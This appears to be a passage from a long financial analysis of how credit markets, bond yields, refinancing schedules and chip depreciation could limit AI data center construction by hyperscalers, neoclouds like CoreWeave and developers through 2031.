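| Applied Digital, Louisiana, for Meta | Bond proposed after a bridge loan | Depends partly on the sale |
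| TeraWulf, Kentucky, for Anthropic | Bond proposed | Depends partly on the sale |

The only possible delay in the table came from a shortage of power. The table probably understates the damage, because developers rarely announce projects that a bank turned down in early talks. Reuters found that companies were shelving some planned bond offerings but named only Nebius. A small developer without a hyperscaler as its tenant could have given up in October without anyone reporting it. There has also been little time for the pullback to affect construction figures. A developer that borrowed in June can keep building through December on that money, just as British railways kept opening lines in 1848.

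### A lull or a lasting limit?

Several investors expect the pullback to be temporary. Oliver Chambers, a portfolio manager at Clark Capital, told MarketWatch that borrowing might start 2027 more slowly while investors worked out the new political rules, but that the number of data centers would not change. Denny Fish of Janus Henderson also expected construction to continue, though he thought its pace and location were now uncertain. Chris Poggi of Ropes & Gray had described lenders deciding whether they had lent as much as they would "this year", so some may be ready to lend again in January. The December offerings fit this view, but neither had been priced when announced.

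Bloomberg Intelligence expects a longer effect on neoclouds. On December 7 it cut its forecast of their capex for 2027 through 2030 by 40%, from $1.27 trillion to $754.8 billion, according to Ad Valorem. Its reasons included high Treasury yields, weaker high-yield credit and the cost of unsecured borrowing, but also delays in power, permits and getting finished sites running. Credit therefore accounts for only part of the cut.

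Portfolio limits could also restrict lending well beyond January. For example, a $10 billion fund that caps AI debt at 10% of its assets would reach its limit by buying $1 billion of five-year bonds in 2026. If the fund grows 5% in 2027, its limit rises by only $50 million. It could buy another $200 million if borrowers repay a fifth of their debt each year, but nothing extra if they repay everything in 2031. Either way, it would lend far less than in 2026 unless it raised the limit. Funds that hold little AI debt could make up the difference, but they would probably want a higher yield.

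The two views are easier to reconcile if they apply to different borrowers. Hyperscalers have been paying somewhat more and still raising very large sums, so for them the pullback is more likely a lull. Developers and neoclouds with weaker tenants face changes that may last. Morgan Stanley expected high-yield issuance to stay limited through the end of the year. It said developers might have to pay more for construction risk, repay more principal before refinancing, or find stronger tenants. It also expected lenders to avoid weakly protected deals as they got more chances to finance chips backed by a stronger company.

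TeraWulf's sale will help show how much a high interest rate matters to a developer with a good lease. Its Kentucky rent would average about $950 million a year. Interest on $5.25 billion would take $433 million of that at CleanSpark's 8.25% yield and $578 million at 11%, close to what Volta paid. The rent would cover the interest in both cases, so the project could probably go ahead even at 11%, but TeraWulf would have about $145 million less each year for running costs, repaying principal and profit.

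## 2027 onward: how much construction needs new borrowing

A company's funding gap is its capex plus dividends and buybacks, minus its operating cash flow. If it could not borrow, the company would have to cover the gap some other way or build less. Companies usually borrow more than this gap, because they also borrow to build up cash, buy other businesses and repay old debts.

### The gap at each company

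Amazon's operating cash flow rose 29% to $168.3 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, but its free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). Alphabet's free cash flow for the third quarter was minus $9.1 billion, as Gerut reported in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (2026). The table compares Amazon and Alphabet with two weaker companies.

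| Company and period | Operating cash ($ billion) | Capex ($ billion) | Shortfall ($ billion) | Shortfall as a share of capex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, year to September 2026 | 168.3 | 210.7 | 42.4 | 20% |
| Alphabet, third quarter of 2026 | 42.3 | 51.4 | 9.1 | 18% |
| Oracle, year to May 2027 (estimate) | 23.5 | 70 | 46.5 | 66% |
| CoreWeave, 2024 | 2.7 | 8.7 | 5.9 | 68% |

The Oracle row uses the top of the company's capex forecast, $95 billion, minus the $25 billion that customers may repay. Its operating cash figure is for the year to February 2026 and is probably too low. Even with $35 billion of operating cash, Oracle would need outside money for half of the remaining $70 billion. That share is closer to CoreWeave's than to Amazon's.

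The shortfalls at Amazon and Alphabet are likely to grow. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion on capex in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Bao reports that Amazon expects to spend significantly more in 2027. Alphabet needs to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan for 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). If its operating cash flow stays at the third-quarter level, its fourth-quarter shortfall will be $21 billion to $31 billion.

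In May, analysts expected Microsoft to have plenty of operating cash left after capex, and Meta to have a little. Microsoft has since spent more than $50 billion in one quarter, a rate of over $200 billion a year. It also sold $25 billion of notes on October 29, according to Atkins (2026), in *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans*. This was its first US investment-grade bond sale in more than nine years, as Azhar (2026) reported in *Microsoft expects to raise $25 billion in US bond sale, source says*. Matt Brill, who runs North American investment-grade credit at the fund manager Invesco, was therefore wrong when he wrote on November 30 that every major hyperscaler except Microsoft had issued debt in 2026 (Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*).

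The totals also show where the mistake is. Brill's figures for dollar bonds from Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle add up to $158 billion. Adding Microsoft's $25 billion gives $183 billion, within $1 billion of the $182 billion that Atkins counts for all five companies.

The shortfalls in the table exclude payments to shareholders. Amazon has traditionally paid no dividend. At late-2025 rates, the other four hyperscalers together pay a little under $50 billion a year in dividends. Buybacks add to this, but companies can stop them quickly.

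### The hyperscalers in 2027 and 2029

Brill expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to reach a low of about minus $200 billion in 2027 and to turn positive by 2029. Analysts' average forecasts, compiled by Vanguard and published in Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers*, put the five companies' capex at $777 billion in 2026, $1.08 trillion in 2027, $1.19 trillion in 2028 and $1.15 trillion in 2029.

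Together these forecasts imply operating cash of about $880 billion in 2027. That is plausible, because operating cash will reach $850 billion if it keeps growing 23% a year from about $690 billion in 2026. The $200 billion shortfall is about 19% of capex, or about 23% with dividends included. So the hyperscalers will probably need outside money for around a fifth of their capex in 2027.

The shortfall is a small difference between two very large numbers, so a small change in either could make it much bigger or smaller. If operating cash came in 10% below $880 billion, the shortfall would grow by almost half, to $288 billion.

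Brill's forecast for 2029 depends heavily on capex leveling off. If capex is $1.15 trillion that year, operating cash would have to grow only 14% a year after 2027 to cover it. If capex instead grew 20% a year, it would reach $1.56 trillion in 2029, and operating cash would have to grow 33% a year. Analysts have repeatedly raised their capex forecasts during this boom, so the hyperscalers may still need to borrow in 2029. But they could stop expanding sooner if lenders made borrowing unattractive.

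### Neoclouds and AI labs

Neoclouds need outside money for most of what they build. Bloomberg Intelligence has reduced its forecast of neocloud capex for 2027 through 2030 to $754.8 billion, or about $190 billion a year. If neoclouds fund 68% of their capex with outside money, as CoreWeave did in 2024, they will have to raise nearly $130 billion a year. The share could be lower for neoclouds whose older contracts already bring in cash.

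AI labs mostly rent compute, so their funding gap is the difference between what they have promised to pay and what they earn. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and compute and infrastructure expenses of $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to filings reported in *Lower-Rated AI Firms May Rely More on Secured Financing* (EconoTimes, 2026). Its commitments of more than $500 billion equal about 28 years of spending at that rate. If they run for ten years, Anthropic would owe an average of more than $50 billion a year, compared with annualized revenue of about $33 billion in the first half of 2026.

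OpenAI's position is similar. Its contract with Oracle alone averages $60 billion a year from 2027, while OpenAI's annualized revenue was close to $70 billion in September 2026. Both labs' revenue has been growing fast enough that it may come to cover their commitments, but until it does they will need investors' money.

When a lab raises money from investors and spends it on cloud computing, the cloud company records the payment as operating cash flow. Forecasts of hyperscalers' operating cash flow therefore already include some money that labs raise from investors. If investors stopped funding the labs, the hyperscalers would have less operating cash flow and a larger funding gap. Oracle would be the most affected because it depends heavily on OpenAI.

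### Forecasts of borrowing

Forecasts for 2027 range from $200 billion to $685 billion, mainly because they measure different things.

| Forecaster | 2027 amount ($ billion) | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Brill | About 200 | Hyperscalers' negative free cash flow, not their borrowing |
| Jeffrey Papai, a Goldman Sachs trader | About 340 | Bonds of hyperscalers and chipmakers |
| Goldman Sachs, July 2026 | About 400 | Investment-grade bonds of the five hyperscalers, worldwide |
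| Goldman Sachs, November 2026 | 440 | Hyperscaler debt |
| Goldman Sachs Asset Management | Over 600 | AI-related debt |
| Bank of America | About 685 | AI-related debt raised in credit markets |

Goldman's forecast for hyperscaler borrowing in 2027 rose during 2026. In July it expected hyperscalers to spend nearly $1.2 trillion on capex in 2027 and borrow 35% of it, or about $400 billion, according to 中财网's *高盛预测2027年科技巨头AI投资35%靠债务* (2026). Estimates of $420 billion probably differ only in rounding, since that is 35% of the full $1.2 trillion. By November 5 hyperscalers had borrowed $296 billion in 2026, more than the $250 billion Goldman had forecast for the whole year. Goldman then expected them to borrow $440 billion in 2027, MarketWatch reported.

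Papai's $340 billion is his own rough estimate, not an official Goldman forecast. Wallstreetcn reports that he assumes $930 billion of capex, 37.5% of it borrowed. Hyperscalers would therefore borrow $349 billion in all currencies, including $244 billion in dollars if the dollar share is 70%. His $50–75 billion for chipmakers brings the dollar total to about $294–319 billion, somewhat below $340 billion. His capex assumption is about $270 billion lower than Goldman's July forecast, which explains much of the difference between the two borrowing estimates.

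Goldman's $440 billion is more than twice Brill's shortfall. Higher expected capex could explain roughly $100 billion of the difference, and dividends nearly $50 billion. The rest may go to buybacks, acquisitions and cash reserves. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of stock, more than four times its free cash flow shortfall. Hyperscalers could therefore borrow much less without cutting construction.

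Bank of America's $685 billion covers a wider group of borrowers. It is 31%, or about $160 billion, above the bank's figure for 2026, and the bank expects almost all of the increase to come from private credit. Goldman expects hyperscalers alone to borrow about $144 billion more than they had borrowed by early November. Both forecasts could be right if hyperscalers do much of their extra borrowing privately or if other AI companies sell fewer bonds. Free Press Journal's *Investors Urged To Remain Selective In 2027* (2026) reports that the $600 billion from Goldman Sachs Asset Management is about a third of the $1.8 trillion it expects companies to invest in AI worldwide.

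Investors would have to supply a lot of new money. Goldman forecasts a record $2.4 trillion of US investment-grade bond sales in 2027, but only $1.15 trillion after subtracting repayments of old bonds, according to 金融界's *高盛预计2027年全球信用债供应创新高 美国投资级发行2.4万亿美元* (2026). If hyperscalers sold 70% of their $440 billion of bonds in dollars, they would account for 13% of all sales but about 27% of the net increase, because few of their old bonds fall due. Goldman also advises clients to hold less technology debt than the market average.

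### The case that lenders matter little

Hyperscalers' debt rose by $365 billion from the end of 2024, while their yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA) rose by $323 billion, according to Brill. At the 5.55% that Microsoft pays on its new ten-year notes, interest on $365 billion is about $20 billion a year, a sixteenth of the increase in earnings. Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market* reports that Ally Betancourt of J.P. Morgan Private Bank thinks concerns about credit quality may be overblown for this reason.

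EBITDA makes companies that buy a lot of chips look more profitable than they are, though, because it excludes depreciation. The five hyperscalers will have spent about $1.19 trillion on capex in 2025 and 2026. If three quarters of that bought equipment that lasts five years, the equipment will lose about $180 billion of value a year, which is more than half of the increase in EBITDA. The companies are still much safer than their negative free cash flow suggests, but less safe than a simple comparison of debt and EBITDA implies.

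Hyperscalers can also easily afford higher interest rates. John Queen, a bond portfolio manager at Capital Group, told Chief Investment Officer that companies expecting returns of 30% to 50% on AI may not care about an extra 50 or 100 basis points. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company could fund its plans. Amazon's cloud business has a $578 billion order backlog, which gives lenders a reason to believe him.

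### The case that lenders matter a great deal

A company with positive free cash flow can go a year without borrowing, but Amazon and Alphabet no longer can unless they use up cash, sell stock or slow their spending. They have also committed to much of their future spending. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet listed $1.08 trillion of commitments stretching past 2031. That is more than six years of operating cash at its third-quarter rate, and some of the commitments would be hard to cancel if credit became scarce.

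Many companies are also borrowing at once. SpaceX, Nvidia and Salesforce each sold $25 billion of bonds in 2026. Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan estimated in September that the five hyperscalers and Nvidia had issued about $320 billion that year, including debt of the special purpose vehicles behind their leases. After adjusting for how long the debts run, he put this at 68% of the US Treasury's new long-term borrowing over the same period. With so many large borrowers to choose from, investors have little reason to accept a low interest rate from any of them.

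Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argues that investors now see hyperscalers as riskier and are not just reacting to the amount of debt. The cost of insuring hyperscalers' debt has risen, while the cost for banks, the largest group of borrowers, has stayed steady. This comparison gives his view some support, but heavy borrowing could still explain the rise, since banks' borrowing has not grown in the same way.

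The evidence suggests that lenders will have little influence over the four strongest hyperscalers in 2027. These companies need outside money for perhaps a fifth of their capex, and they can raise it elsewhere or pay somewhat more to borrow. Lenders have far more influence over Oracle and the neoclouds, which need outside money for half to two thirds of their capex.

### Would strong builders take over from weak ones?

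Morgan Stanley strategists Vishwanath Tirupattur and Vishwas Patkar expect the four biggest hyperscalers to keep to their plans, while companies with lower credit ratings may have to limit capex. They also expect weaker companies to borrow more against specific assets or rely on support from stronger companies, EconoTimes reported. S&P similarly thinks that in 2027 weaker borrowers could pay more and lose access to credit sooner, though a complete shutoff is unlikely, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Warns AI Buildout Could Raise Credit Risks in 2027* (2026).

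If they are right, tight credit may have a larger effect on which companies build than on how much is built in total. Other companies could use the chips from a neocloud's canceled order or the grid connection at a site a developer gives up. Hyperscalers could use both because they have customers waiting. Amazon CEO Andy Jassy said customers were taking new capacity almost as fast as the company could install it.

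A company taking over a 100-megawatt site would have to pay for the building, the chips or both. Together, they cost $2.1 billion to $3.1 billion. If a developer failed after finishing the building, its lenders might sell it at a discount, and the new owner would spend most of its money on chips. The new owner would also need the power contract, and might have to redesign the building if the developer had planned it for another tenant.

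Bloomberg Intelligence cut its four-year forecast of neocloud capex by about $515 billion, or nearly $130 billion a year. If hyperscalers replaced all of it, their 2027 capex would rise by about 12%, but their free cash flow shortfall would grow from $200 billion to about $330 billion. Investors already worry about hyperscalers' current spending. Amazon's shares fell 7% after its October results, partly because of how much cash it was using.

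Hyperscalers would therefore probably buy the best sites and leave many others. A site in Texas with power available next year is worth buying, but one that can't connect to the grid until 2030 may not be. No hyperscaler is yet known to have bought a large project because its developer could not borrow.

They have been more willing to lend their credit, as Google did when it backstopped TeraWulf's tenants. Google has even supported Anthropic, whose AI models compete with its own, so rivalry does not seem to be a serious obstacle. But if several tenants failed at once, Google would have to pay on all of their guarantees.

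Oracle's construction, much of which is for OpenAI, would be harder to shift to another company than a small developer's. Microsoft would be an obvious replacement because it already works closely with OpenAI. But it would have to take on long leases and rely heavily on OpenAI, the customer that worries Oracle's lenders.

### Stock sales

The strongest companies can raise large sums by issuing a small amount of new stock. Microsoft was worth about $3.2 trillion after its shares fell in January 2026, so new shares equal to 1% of that would raise about $32 billion, more than its October bond sale raised. Cutting buybacks has nearly the same effect, because the company keeps cash it would have spent on its own shares.

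Papai nevertheless expects hyperscalers to sell less stock in 2027, so he thinks they will borrow a larger share of their capex. Stock sales also work poorly for neoclouds, which need them most, because their share prices tend to fall when lenders become cautious, as CoreWeave's did in 2026. They then have to sell more shares to raise the same amount.

### Private credit

Private credit would have to grow quickly to supply the extra $160 billion that Bank of America expects. At the average loan size in the BIS paper, that would take nearly a thousand loans, so most of the growth would have to come from very large deals. Such deals are possible, as banks and Blackstone showed in October when they announced $63 billion of financing for Anthropic's compute, according to EconoTimes.

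Private credit gives AI builders more flexible terms, but it adds less new money than the separate forecasts suggest, because private lenders get much of their money from the same insurers and pension funds that buy bonds. Papai estimated in October that in 2027 AI companies would sell $275 billion of investment-grade debt maturing in seven years or less. He expects it to make up 20% to 25% of all such debt, up from about 10% in 2026, according to the Taiwanese news site Anue. Regional banks, utilities and OpenAI's chip loans would then compete for the same insurers' money.

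### Guarantees from chipmakers

A chipmaker can promise lenders to cover part of their losses if a buyer of its chips defaults. The buyer can then borrow at a lower rate, and the chipmaker makes a sale. This resembles Lucent's loans to telecom carriers, except that the chipmaker pays nothing unless the buyer defaults.

These arrangements may become one of the main sources of money for AI labs. Anue reports that companies were preparing about $150 billion of chip financing in October, including projects involving the chipmaker Broadcom that would supply Anthropic and OpenAI. The price of insuring Broadcom's debt against default reached a record 136 basis points that month, though the guarantees may not be the only reason.

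Like Meta's guarantee at Hyperion, these would probably fall due when the guarantor's own business was weakening. Chipmakers might also change their policies, which makes their future support for customers harder to predict.

### Prepayment by customers

Customers can pay for part of the construction in advance. CoreWeave's customers usually do, and some of Oracle's may. A builder pays no interest on a prepayment and can keep the money even if credit markets close.

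How much prepayment reduces the need for borrowing depends on the customer. If Meta prepays a neocloud, the cash comes from its advertising business and does not depend on lenders. An AI lab usually has to raise the money first. A 20% prepayment on a $300 billion contract like OpenAI's with Oracle would be $60 billion, close to OpenAI's annualized revenue in September 2026. The builder would borrow less, but OpenAI would have to find investors willing to take the risk instead.

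## 2027 to 2031: debts that must be refinanced

A developer may have to borrow again even if it never starts another project. Construction loans usually end soon after the building opens, and many high-yield data center bonds last only five years, while the leases that support them last 15 to 20. Rallies' *Data-Center Developer Sells $999M 9% Junk Bonds for 50MW SoftBank-Leased Facility* describes one such bond, which pays for a building in Austin, Texas, that a SoftBank subsidiary will rent for 15 years. Five years of rent will not repay $999 million, so most of it will fall due in a balloon payment at the end. British railways had the same problem with their debentures in 1866.

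The amount a developer still owes when its bonds mature depends on the contract. Core Scientific, which is developing six data centers for CoreWeave, agreed to repay 11.5% of its $3.3 billion of junk bonds each year, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). After four such payments it would still owe about $1.8 billion. Octus reports that Yondr, a London-based developer, arranged a bond of roughly $715 million with no principal due until maturity. Some contracts fall in between. White & Case notes that developers often have to spend half of a site's surplus cash on offers to buy back bonds before they can pay themselves a dividend.

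### When the debts fall due

CoreWeave (2026) published a repayment schedule for the $25.1 billion it owed at the end of March 2026. The table adds the $2.75 billion of notes that CoreWeave sold in April. It also lists four bonds from earlier sections: TeraWulf's for Lake Mariner, CleanSpark's, and the two that Applied Digital and TeraWulf proposed in December.

| Year due | CoreWeave ($ billion) | Four data center bonds ($ billion) |
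|---|---|---|
| April to December 2026 | 6.1 | 0 |
| 2027 | 5.7 | 0 |
| 2028 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 2029 | 2.9 | 0 |
| 2030 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 2031 or later | 7.1 | 9.0 |

The second column counts each bond at its final maturity, though CleanSpark will repay part of its bond sooner. The CoreWeave figures are now too low because its debt had grown to $46.9 billion by September.

CoreWeave's chip loans barely appear in the last two rows, because the company repays nearly all of that principal by the end of 2029. Most of the remaining debt is notes that each fall due in a single payment. CoreWeave owes $2 billion in June 2030, then $1.75 billion in February 2031, $2.75 billion that October and $2.6 billion that December. The December notes are convertible, so their holders will take shares instead of cash if CoreWeave's share price is high enough.

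CoreWeave would have to pay high interest to sell such notes today. It sold the last $1 billion of its October 2031 notes in April at 102 cents on the dollar, with 9.75% interest, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on CoreWeave’s US$1 Billion Senior Notes Offering* (2026). Six months later, EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yield Briefly Tops 16% as Earnings Week Begins* (2026) reported that their yield had briefly passed 16%. That yield implies a price of about 79 cents. In November, Dina's *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (2026) reported that the company would not take on new unsecured debt for the time being, although its revenue had grown 168% in a year.

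CoreWeave can wait because its first large unsecured repayment is more than three years away. Until then, a closed bond market would limit its growth more than threaten its survival. The danger is greater in 2031. CoreWeave's annual report, quoted in *Wiki/Primary documents*, describes a contract with OpenAI worth up to $6.5 billion that runs to May 2031 and one with Meta worth up to $14.2 billion that runs to December 2031. Investors asked to refinance the October notes will want to know what business will follow those contracts.

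Oracle has spread its own debt over decades. A balance sheet from before its February 2026 bond sale lists $8.1 billion due within a year and $100 billion due later. Oracle raised $43 billion of debt in the year to May 2026, so it needs lenders far more to fund new construction than to repay old bonds.

The companies building sites for Oracle have more debt to refinance. Banks will want their $56 billion of construction loans in Texas, Wisconsin and New Mexico replaced with longer-term debt like the Michigan bonds, which requires bond investors to trust Oracle to pay its rent. At the end of August, Oracle had signed $288 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap* (2026). Its operating cash flow that quarter was about $23 billion, but nearly half came from customer prepayments, which may not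 continue at that rate.

Companies sold about $55 billion of AI-related high-yield bonds in the first nine months of 2026, while White & Case's figures imply less than $14 billion for all of 2025. If most of these bonds run for five years, about four times as much will fall due in 2031 as in 2030. Borrowers usually try to refinance a year or more ahead, because auditors may question whether a company can survive when it has a large debt due within 12 months. Much of the pressure to refinance could therefore come in 2029 and 2030.

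These borrowers will also ask for new money. Gorbounov and Amdekar (2026) estimate that the seven largest AI infrastructure companies without investment-grade ratings may need more than $400 billion over four years to reach their announced capacity. A fund near its limit for AI debt would have to choose between renewing an old loan and financing a new building.

### When a good building cannot repay its loan

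Suppose a finished site earns $450 million a year after running costs and has $3.2 billion of bonds falling due. Its tenant pays on time. New lenders want the income to be 1.25 times the debt payments, so the site can pay them $360 million a year. The amount it can borrow is

360 × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / r

where r is the interest rate and n is the number of years over which it repays the loan.

| Repayment period | Loan at 7% ($ billion) | Loan at 9% ($ billion) | Loan at 11% ($ billion) |
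|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 3.28 | 2.90 | 2.59 |
| 12 years | 2.86 | 2.58 | 2.34 |
| 10 years | 2.53 | 2.31 | 2.12 |

With 15 years to repay, the owner can replace the old bonds at 7% and have a little left over. At 11%, the owner is about $0.6 billion short, even though the building is the same. The break-even rate is about 7.4%, so rates have very little room to rise.

The repayment period matters as much as the interest rate because lenders generally want their money back before the lease ends. If a 15-year lease began three years before the bonds mature, only 12 years remain to repay the new debt, and the owner is about $0.3 billion short even at 7%. A 20-year lease avoids this problem, so TeraWulf's Kentucky leases with Anthropic are more useful to lenders than their size alone suggests.

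The owner has the clearest reason to fill a $0.6 billion gap. After payments to the new lenders, the site earns its owner $90 million a year. Investing $0.6 billion to keep that income for 15 years returns about 12% a year, plus whatever the building is worth afterward. An owner that has the cash, or can raise it by selling shares, should probably invest.

An owner without cash could borrow the $0.6 billion from a junior lender, who gets paid only after the main lenders. At 14%, interest alone would take $86 million of the $90 million. The tenant might help by extending its lease or prepaying rent, and a hyperscaler could guarantee the rent so that lenders accept a thinner margin. The existing bondholders could also agree to wait, usually in return for a higher rate and some repayment now. If none of these parties helps, the site probably gets a new owner.

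Luck with timing could decide which of these happens. In June 2026, Applied Digital borrowed $1.59 billion at 7% for a North Dakota building that CoreWeave will use, down from the 10% yield the same project faced six months earlier, according to The Next Web's *CoreWeave’s borrowing costs just fell from 10% to 7%*. For the site in the example, that difference is worth about $540 million over a 15-year loan. By September, CleanSpark was paying 8.25%.

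Owners can refinance as soon as a building is finished rather than wait for the loan's final year. A finished building should be cheaper to finance because the lender no longer bears the construction risk. A fall in interest rates can also help. Owners who borrowed nearly the whole cost and repay nothing early, like Yondr, are in the weakest position. S&P Global says busts typically involve higher leverage and more aggressive financing.

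### How long do chips earn money?

Refinancing is harder for chips, because a lender in 2031 will not accept a 2026 chip as security unless somebody still wants to rent it. Estimates of a chip's useful life range from three to seven years, and most of the disagreement is about how long it stays profitable rather than how fast it wears out. A working chip is worthless to its owner once its rent falls below the cost of its electricity and space, and the owner may replace it sooner if a newer chip would earn more in the same space.

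The argument that chips have a short useful life is based on how fast new chips improve. Amazon has already shortened the useful life it assumes for some servers in its accounts. Cleary Gottlieb describes worries about a "GPU debt treadmill", in which chips (GPUs) become commercially obsolete before the longer-term debts on the buildings that house them are due. Older buildings may also need better power and cooling equipment to take new chips.

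CoreWeave has the best evidence that AI chips have a long life. On CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), in August, finance chief Nitin Agrawal said that the company had rented out A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, under a contract that runs into 2029. He also said that older chips were largely sold out, at prices equal to or above those of about a year earlier. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that, according to management, chips from the Ampere generation, which includes the A100, and the later Hopper generation cost 30% to 50% more to rent in the third quarter than in the second.

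These are a seller's statements, not an independent price index, and Agrawal said that only a very limited part of the fleet was coming up for renewal. They are still strong evidence against a fixed three-year life, because a six-year-old design is not obsolete if customers pay more for it than they did the year before. They are much weaker evidence of what a 2026 chip will earn in 2031, because they date from a severe shortage.

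The value of old chips also depends on what is scarce. When new chips are scarce, customers settle for old ones. But when chips are plentiful and electricity is scarce, owners have good reason to replace old chips with new ones that do more work with the same power. Old chips could therefore lose value quickly even while demand for AI keeps growing.

Depreciation policies cannot settle the question, since they record a company's own estimate of how long its chips will last. On $10 billion of chips, a six-year schedule reduces profit by $1.7 billion a year and a three-year schedule by $3.3 billion. Neither charge is a cash payment. After three years, the chips are still worth $5 billion in the accounts under the six-year schedule and nothing under the three-year schedule. That difference can affect how much a company can borrow when a loan's limit depends on the chips' accounting value, as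 it did in some of CoreWeave's early loans.

### When a loan outlasts its chips

CoreWeave says that revenue from a typical five-year customer contract fully repays the debt on the chips used for it. Its repayment schedule supports this, since little chip debt remains after 2029. With a loan repaid this way, when the chips become obsolete matters mainly to CoreWeave, which keeps whatever they earn after the contract ends.

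The $2.6 billion loan of August 2026 is different because it lasts about five years, while the customer contracts behind it average three. If CoreWeave repays it in equal yearly payments at 10% interest, it will still owe about $1.2 billion when the average contract ends. It will then need to earn about $690 million a year from three-year-old chips for two more years. That looks easy at the rental prices of late 2026. If those prices had halved by then, CoreWeave would probably have to cover part of the payments from its other business.

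Of CoreWeave's $46.9 billion of debt, $41.6 billion is recourse debt, meaning that lenders can pursue the company itself and not only the assets behind the loan. Recourse protects each lender against one bad batch of chips, but it helps much less if chip rents fall everywhere, because all the lenders would then be pursuing the same company.

CoreWeave has little cash to spare. Its interest expense in the third quarter was $846 million, more than twice its adjusted operating income of $379 million, according to Global Data Center Hub. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the strain, because operating income is calculated after subtracting depreciation, which is not a cash expense. But principal repayments on chip loans use up much of the cash that depreciation seems to leave. CoreWeave is relying partly on its customers for the rest of the cash it needs, and expected about $9 billion in prepayments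 and deposits over three months.

### What happens in a default

No large AI data center is known to have gone through foreclosure, so the likely order of events in one has to be inferred from contracts and ordinary bankruptcy practice.

Trouble usually starts before a borrower misses a payment. If a site's income falls below the level in its covenants, the lenders can keep its spare cash. They may also hold a reserve. CoreWeave's $8.5 billion loan of March 2026 requires its subsidiary to set aside about three months of debt payments and running costs. If the subsidiary defaults, it must repay the whole loan at once. It could not do so, so the clause's real purpose is to make the borrower negotiate. Lenders often grant more time in exchange for a fee, a higher rate or more of the owner's money.

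The consequences depend on whether the owner or the tenant has failed. If the owner cannot refinance but the tenant is still paying, the tenant can normally stay. Lenders commonly sign an agreement to respect the lease as long as the tenant pays rent, and US bankruptcy law lets a tenant remain when the owner goes bankrupt. A backstop does not apply in this case, because it covers the tenant's rent and not the owner's debt.

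If the tenant fails, the backstop pays, up to its limit, while the landlord looks for another tenant. Without a backstop, a long lease is worth less than it appears, because a bankrupt tenant can reject the lease and US law limits the landlord's claim for lost future rent to at most three years' worth. The landlord might recover only part of that claim.

Neoclouds are more complicated because one lender may have a claim on the chips and another on the building. If CoreWeave stopped paying rent at one of Core Scientific's sites, the building's bondholders would want a paying tenant quickly, and Cleary Gottlieb cites S&P's view that landlords may not give struggling neoclouds much leeway. The chip lenders would want the machines left running where they are. If chips lose their value evenly over five years, $1 billion of them loses about $17 million in value for every month they sit idle. The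 chip lenders would probably pay the rent themselves rather than leave the chips idle for long.

Lenders who seize a site rarely remove the machines. The lenders on CoreWeave's March loan have first claim on the shares of the subsidiary that owns the chips and on nearly all of that subsidiary's assets. By taking the shares, they would get a working company with its customer contracts in place, unless those contracts let customers leave when the owner changes. They would then need somebody to run it, and CoreWeave's staff and software would be hard to replace at short notice.

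Lenders who sell a site would not necessarily lose much. A buyer who wants a 12% return over 15 years could pay about $3.07 billion for the site that earns $450 million a year. The bondholders would recover 96% of their $3.2 billion, before legal costs, and the original owner would lose its entire investment. The bondholders would recover far less from a site full of old chips with no customers.

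### The machines keep running, but the next site may not start

A finished site is worth operating as long as it earns more than its running costs, regardless of its debt. A failed refinancing therefore mostly changes who owns the site, as it did with fiber networks that came out of bankruptcy. Customers might lose some service during the handover. Chips would sit idle for long only if rental income no longer covered electricity and upkeep, or if owners and lenders spent months fighting over them.

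An unfinished site is much more vulnerable. It has no income to divide among creditors and needs more cash before it can earn any. If it is delayed, it can also lose its tenant and its backstop. Lenders would have to put in more money to protect their existing loans, and some would prefer to stop lending. The computing capacity would then come online late or at another site.

Refinancing also takes money from new projects even when nobody defaults. If the owner in the example spends $0.6 billion to keep its finished site, it cannot use that money as equity in its next site. With lenders covering 60% of construction costs, it would have supported about $1.5 billion of new buildings, or roughly 110 to 190 megawatts at Cleary Gottlieb's shell cost.

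## What credit limits mean for forecasts of AI compute

If developers and neoclouds cannot pay for their next sites, the world will have less compute than forecasters expect. Forecasters often multiply the growth in spending by the growth in computation per dollar. If companies spend 1.7 times as much each year and each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation, yearly purchases of compute grow 1.7 × 1.4 = 2.38 times. Lenders mainly influence spending, while computation per dollar depends more on chip design and demand for chips.

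### Current growth rates

Forecasters often measure compute in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly triple the total a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI assumes that spending grows about 70% a year and that chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together, these rates multiply compute by 2.2 a year, which Epoch AI gives as a range of two to three times.

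Recent chip sales fit that range. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the computing power added each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly six in 2023. If spending grew by a factor of 1.7 a year over that period, each dollar bought about 1.47 times as much computing power as the year before. The 1.4 used above lies between this figure and Epoch AI's 1.3.

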